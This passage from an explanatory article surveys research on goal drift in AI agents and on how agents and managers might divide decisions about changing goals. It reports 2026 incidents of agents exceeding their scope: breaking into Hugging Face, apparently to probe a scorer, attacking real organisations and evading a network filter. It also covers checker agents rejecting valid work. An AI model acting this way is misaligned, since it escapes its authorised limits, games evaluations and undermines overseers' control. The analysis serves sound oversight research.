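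Some models also failed to follow a legitimate goal change. Menon and colleagues let a model pursue profit for 15 steps, then edited its instructions to demand low emissions, without adding a message about the edit. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, while the version of Sonnet that reasons before answering usually switched. In another test, the instructions set one goal and a user's message then asked for the opposite. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini kept to the instructions in every run, whereas the Gemini models and standard Sonnet usually did as the user asked. An agent must be able to tell who can change its goal, and these models differed in whether they let a user do so.

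Some of these failures occur even when the agent still has the goal in its input. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) separates *commitment drift*, in which the intention is no longer in the model's input, from *binding drift*, in which the intention and its object remain in the input but the model no longer connects them. An agent with commitment drift might stop correcting the sales records, while one with binding drift might correct the records for the wrong month. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026), a benchmark in which users revise or withdraw requests partway through, found errors of the second type. Agents often correctly dropped a goal that the user had deleted, but when the user replaced a value, a common error was to put the new value in the wrong place.

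Programming agents seem to give up some instructions more readily than others. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents built software features under a constraint, and drift was much stronger in one direction than the other. It lists the model's values, pressure from the surroundings and accumulated context as likely factors.

None of these scores distinguish a bad change of goal from a good one, because they count every departure from the instructions as drift. In Menon and colleagues' second simulation, the model has to place insured emergency patients ahead of uninsured ones, while critically ill patients have a 20% chance of dying at each step. A model that moves a dying patient to the front gets a worse score, although many people would say it had detected a problem with the goal. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI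 Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reports that evaluators still have no standard criterion for separating acceptable adaptation from drift. They are unlikely to find a purely technical one, because the difference depends on what the person in charge would accept.

### Agents that exceeded their scope in 2026

In 2026, several agents went beyond what their developers had authorised, and most of these cases look like harmful ways of pursuing the original goal. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking evaluation broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR investigated and judged that their main motive seemed to be finding out how the evaluation's scoring program worked. That is an extreme way to try to do well in a test, although learning about the scorer may also have become a subgoal that took priority over the test itself.

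The same month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, Anadolu Agency reported. The models were presumably still pursuing the goal of the test, but against real targets. In September, according to the Press Trust of India, an OpenAI agent in a training run got around a network filter and asked an outside chatbot questions. This agent also seems to have used a forbidden method to pursue its assigned goal.

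Two other cases are harder to classify because the evidence doesn't establish whether the model had adopted a new goal or was exceeding its limits while pursuing the old one. The UK's AI Security Institute found that an early version of GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber safeguards switched off, sometimes attacked targets outside its scope in a simulation without being asked. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

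None of the five cases clearly shows an agent concluding from a result that its assigned goal was wrong, so a rule that requires approval only for new goals could have missed most of them. In the sales report example, an agent still trying to get a matching total might log in to the accountants' system with a password it has found. Its goal hasn't changed, so it would have nothing to submit for approval. Limits on what an agent may access or change therefore have to apply whatever its goal is.

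### When should an agent call a person?

Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Human Tool*, turn the usual arrangement around and let the agent run the task and call on a person as it would call a program. They give three grounds for a call:

- *capability*, when the work needs judgement, creativity or action in the physical world that the person can supply better;
- *information*, when the person has expertise, private facts or preferences that the agent can't see;
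- *authority*, when somebody has to give permission or take responsibility.

The sales report involves all three reasons for an agent to turn to a person: capability, information and authority. Somebody may have to fetch the invoices from the warehouse, which the agent can't do. The manager knows whether the accountants have already used the false figures. An employee with the right to change financial records has to authorise the correction. Better models and wider access to data should reduce how often an agent needs people for capability and information, but they don't give it authority.

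In Tang and colleagues' experiment, 32 people each did two short tasks with GPT-4o, either planning trips or writing story outlines. They directed the model in one task, and in the other the model directed the work and asked them questions. Trip plans met 86.7% of the requirements when the model was in charge and 72.7% when the person was. Story outlines also scored higher when the model was in charge, and people found them less tiring to produce that way.

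This is some evidence against having a person hold the whole plan, but the sessions lasted only 15 minutes and the trip requirements were fixed. Asking someone for a preference also fills a gap in a goal without changing it. Some participants said the strong guidance carried them along, which would be worrying in a task where they needed to notice that the goal was wrong.

Occasional help can make a large difference when the helper knows something the agent doesn't. Magentic-UI, an experimental web agent from Microsoft Research, shows users its plan and can ask them questions. In results reported in 2025, it correctly answered 30.3% of GAIA, a set of questions with stored answers, when working alone and 51.9% with a simulated user who had extra information about each task. It asked for help in only 10% of the tasks, about 1.1 times in each, so these requests can explain less than half of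 the 21.6-percentage-point gain. The rest probably came from other contact with the user, such as comments on the plan or help with the final answer. The simulated user was also a language model that was always available to reply.

*ReInAgent* (Jia, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a phone assistant that comes closer to goal revision. Asked to order a particular milk tea for no more than 15 yuan, the assistant finds that the drink costs more, tells the user and asks for a new budget. It then rewrites the request and the remaining steps. A phone agent that couldn't ask might buy something else or keep repeating the same steps.

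Across five shopping and travel apps, the assistant noticed 32 of 41 such conflicts (78%). Even a user with good judgement can't resolve the other nine, because she never hears about them. When Jia and colleagues removed the step that compares the screen with the request, the share fell to 56%. These conflicts were also easy to notice, because the screen contradicted a number or a name in the request. The request to repair the sales calculation, by contrast, contains nothing that a correct calculation would visibly contradict.

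### Four ways to divide the decision

A company could divide the work between the agent and the manager in at least four ways. The table shows how often a person has to answer after setting the task. The second column is for the sales report, which has 12 results. The third is for a research task with 40 results, assuming that 53% of them are surprising, as in the biologists' laboratories, and that one changes the goal.

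| Arrangement | Sales report | Research task |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves a branching plan beforehand | 1 | 1 |
| The agent replans freely under a fixed goal | 0 | 0 |
| The agent stops at every surprise | 1 | 21 |
| The agent proposes a new goal and a person approves it | 1 | 1 |

A *branching plan* needs one approval, however long the task, if it covers everything that happens. Approving it can take a while, since the computer-use plans in CaMeL-NOVA averaged about forty branches. The manager's team hadn't thought of false records, so the plan would have had no branch for them and the agent would have gone on to make the wrong repair.

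Defenders of static plans can answer that the plan should end with an instruction to stop and report anything unforeseen, which would require one more consultation. They can also point out that a person has seen every action the agent might take, and that text the agent reads while working can't add new actions. These arguments are strong for payroll but weaker for research, where people would have to approve branches for discoveries that nobody has made yet.

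*Free replanning under a fixed goal* takes none of the manager's time until the work is finished. The agent can change any step, but it doesn't consider whether the goal is wrong. *OneDayAgent* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores the user's original request, divides it into subtasks, and compares the finished product with the request at the end. On 104 everyday tasks, its average score was 0.771 with neither the division nor the final check, 0.804 with the check alone, and 0.821 with both. The check keeps the agent from forgetting the request, even when the request is a bad one. If an agent corrected the sales records and left the calculation unchanged, such a check might send it back to repair the calculation.

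The usual defence is to set a broad goal, such as "sales figures we can trust", that covers correcting the records. McKenney and Ruml's ship likewise began to patrol without having patrolling as a goal. This works when the person who sets the goal understands how much she is authorising. A manager who asks for trustworthy figures probably doesn't mean to authorise changes to the company's financial records.

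An agent that *stops at every surprise* only has to write down what it expects and compare each result with that. It doesn't have to judge goals. In the sales report it would stop once, at the note on change 617, and the person would tell it to compare the records with the invoices. But the agent would then expect mismatches, so the list of false records, which is the result that changes the goal, would not surprise it. It would stop there only if the person had asked to see the list.

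In research, the difficulty is the number of stops. Twenty-one stops of three minutes take about an hour, and most would concern faulty methods. Defenders of the stops could have the agent repeat a surprising experiment before stopping. When biologists followed up 154 surprises, 84 recurred, and at that rate the 21 stops would fall to about 11. Defenders could also argue that an hour is short compared with six days of work on a mistaken conclusion, as when the agent in Kirgis and colleagues' study gave up on finding a detector and set out to show that none could exist.

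An agent that *proposes a new goal* investigates further before it contacts the manager. It reads the note, compares the records without changing them, and reports that the calculation is right but the data are wrong. It then suggests correcting the records and waits for her answer. The manager answers once, with the evidence in front of her, and she may reject the proposal or choose something the agent hasn't thought of, such as having the accountants decide.

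This arrangement depends on the agent recognising that the goal needs to change. T-ARTUE's confident mistakes and the nine conflicts that the phone assistant overlooked are both failures to do this. An agent may also take the old goal too literally to look any further. Defenders can reply that the other arrangements have the same weakness or a worse one, and that a person can still check the agent's work without being asked. T-ARTUE did nearly as well in the end when its expert noticed only one mistake in five. Similarly, a manager who reads a sample of the agent's results might catch enough of what it doesn't report, although a wrong correction to financial records could do damage before she saw it.

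For the sales report, proposing a new goal seems the best of the four arrangements. It requires only one answer, from a person who has both the facts and the right to decide. However, none of the studies above compares the four arrangements on the same tasks. The ranking could change for an agent that rarely notices when a goal is wrong, because it would do better with frequent stops.

### Approving out of habit

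A person who approves every proposal adds little except delay, and some evidence suggests that people approve too readily. Most users in the *Plan-Then-Execute* study trusted plans that contained errors, and reviewers at the software company approved about twice as many changes without comment after AI increased the number submitted. Goal changes should be rare, so a manager who sees one proposal a month is less likely to approve it out of habit than a programmer who confirms fifty commands a day. That advantage disappears if people approve goal changes and routine commands with the same button.

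How the agent asks probably matters too. Asking "The records are wrong. Shall I correct them?" invites a yes. T-ARTUE's experts could confirm a guess, but when it asked them to pick a goal, they had to choose one themselves. An agent could likewise ask the manager to choose between keeping the old goal, adopting the new one or stopping, and list the consequences of each.

A company can also measure whether its approvers are paying attention by planting a few proposals that it knows are bad and making sure none of them can take effect. If a manager rejects 10 of 20, her true detection rate is probably between about 30% and 70%. Twenty planted proposals would be far too many for a task whose goal changes once, but the company could spread them across a department over a year.

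### When the goal changes its wording

Even a well-considered approval can lose its meaning if the text of the goal changes afterwards. Agents on long tasks regularly summarise their history to save space. According to *The Horizon Gap*, the survey of AI agents on long tasks, a summary can drop a safety constraint set at the start of the work because nothing in the later steps has made it seem relevant. Suppose the manager approves "correct the currency labels that disagree with an invoice, and keep a copy". Two summaries later, this could read "correct the currency labels". The agent might then change records that have no invoice, keep no copy, and truthfully report that it was following its goal.

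Dividing a task among several agents can have a similar effect. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* describes checking agents that reject work that already meets the overall goal, because they give too much weight to their own job of accepting only answers that are beyond doubt. These agents are working to a stricter version of the main goal, though nobody has changed it.

The simplest protection is to keep the approved wording in a file that the agent can read but not edit, along with the approver's name and the date. The agent should reread the file before any step it can't undo, and a program can check that the text hasn't changed. Zheng and colleagues' system does part of this by keeping the original request available when it compresses the history. When a person revises the goal, she should announce the change as well as edit the file, since some of Menon and colleagues'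 models carried on as before after a silent edit.

She also has to say what should happen to work already done for the old goal. After one change of goal in the trading simulation, newer models that had taken over from GPT-4o mini put new money into the right shares but kept the wrong ones they had inherited. An agent that has deleted the currency conversion and is then told to correct the records could make the same kind of mistake. It might correct every label but not restore the conversion, so the total would still be wrong.
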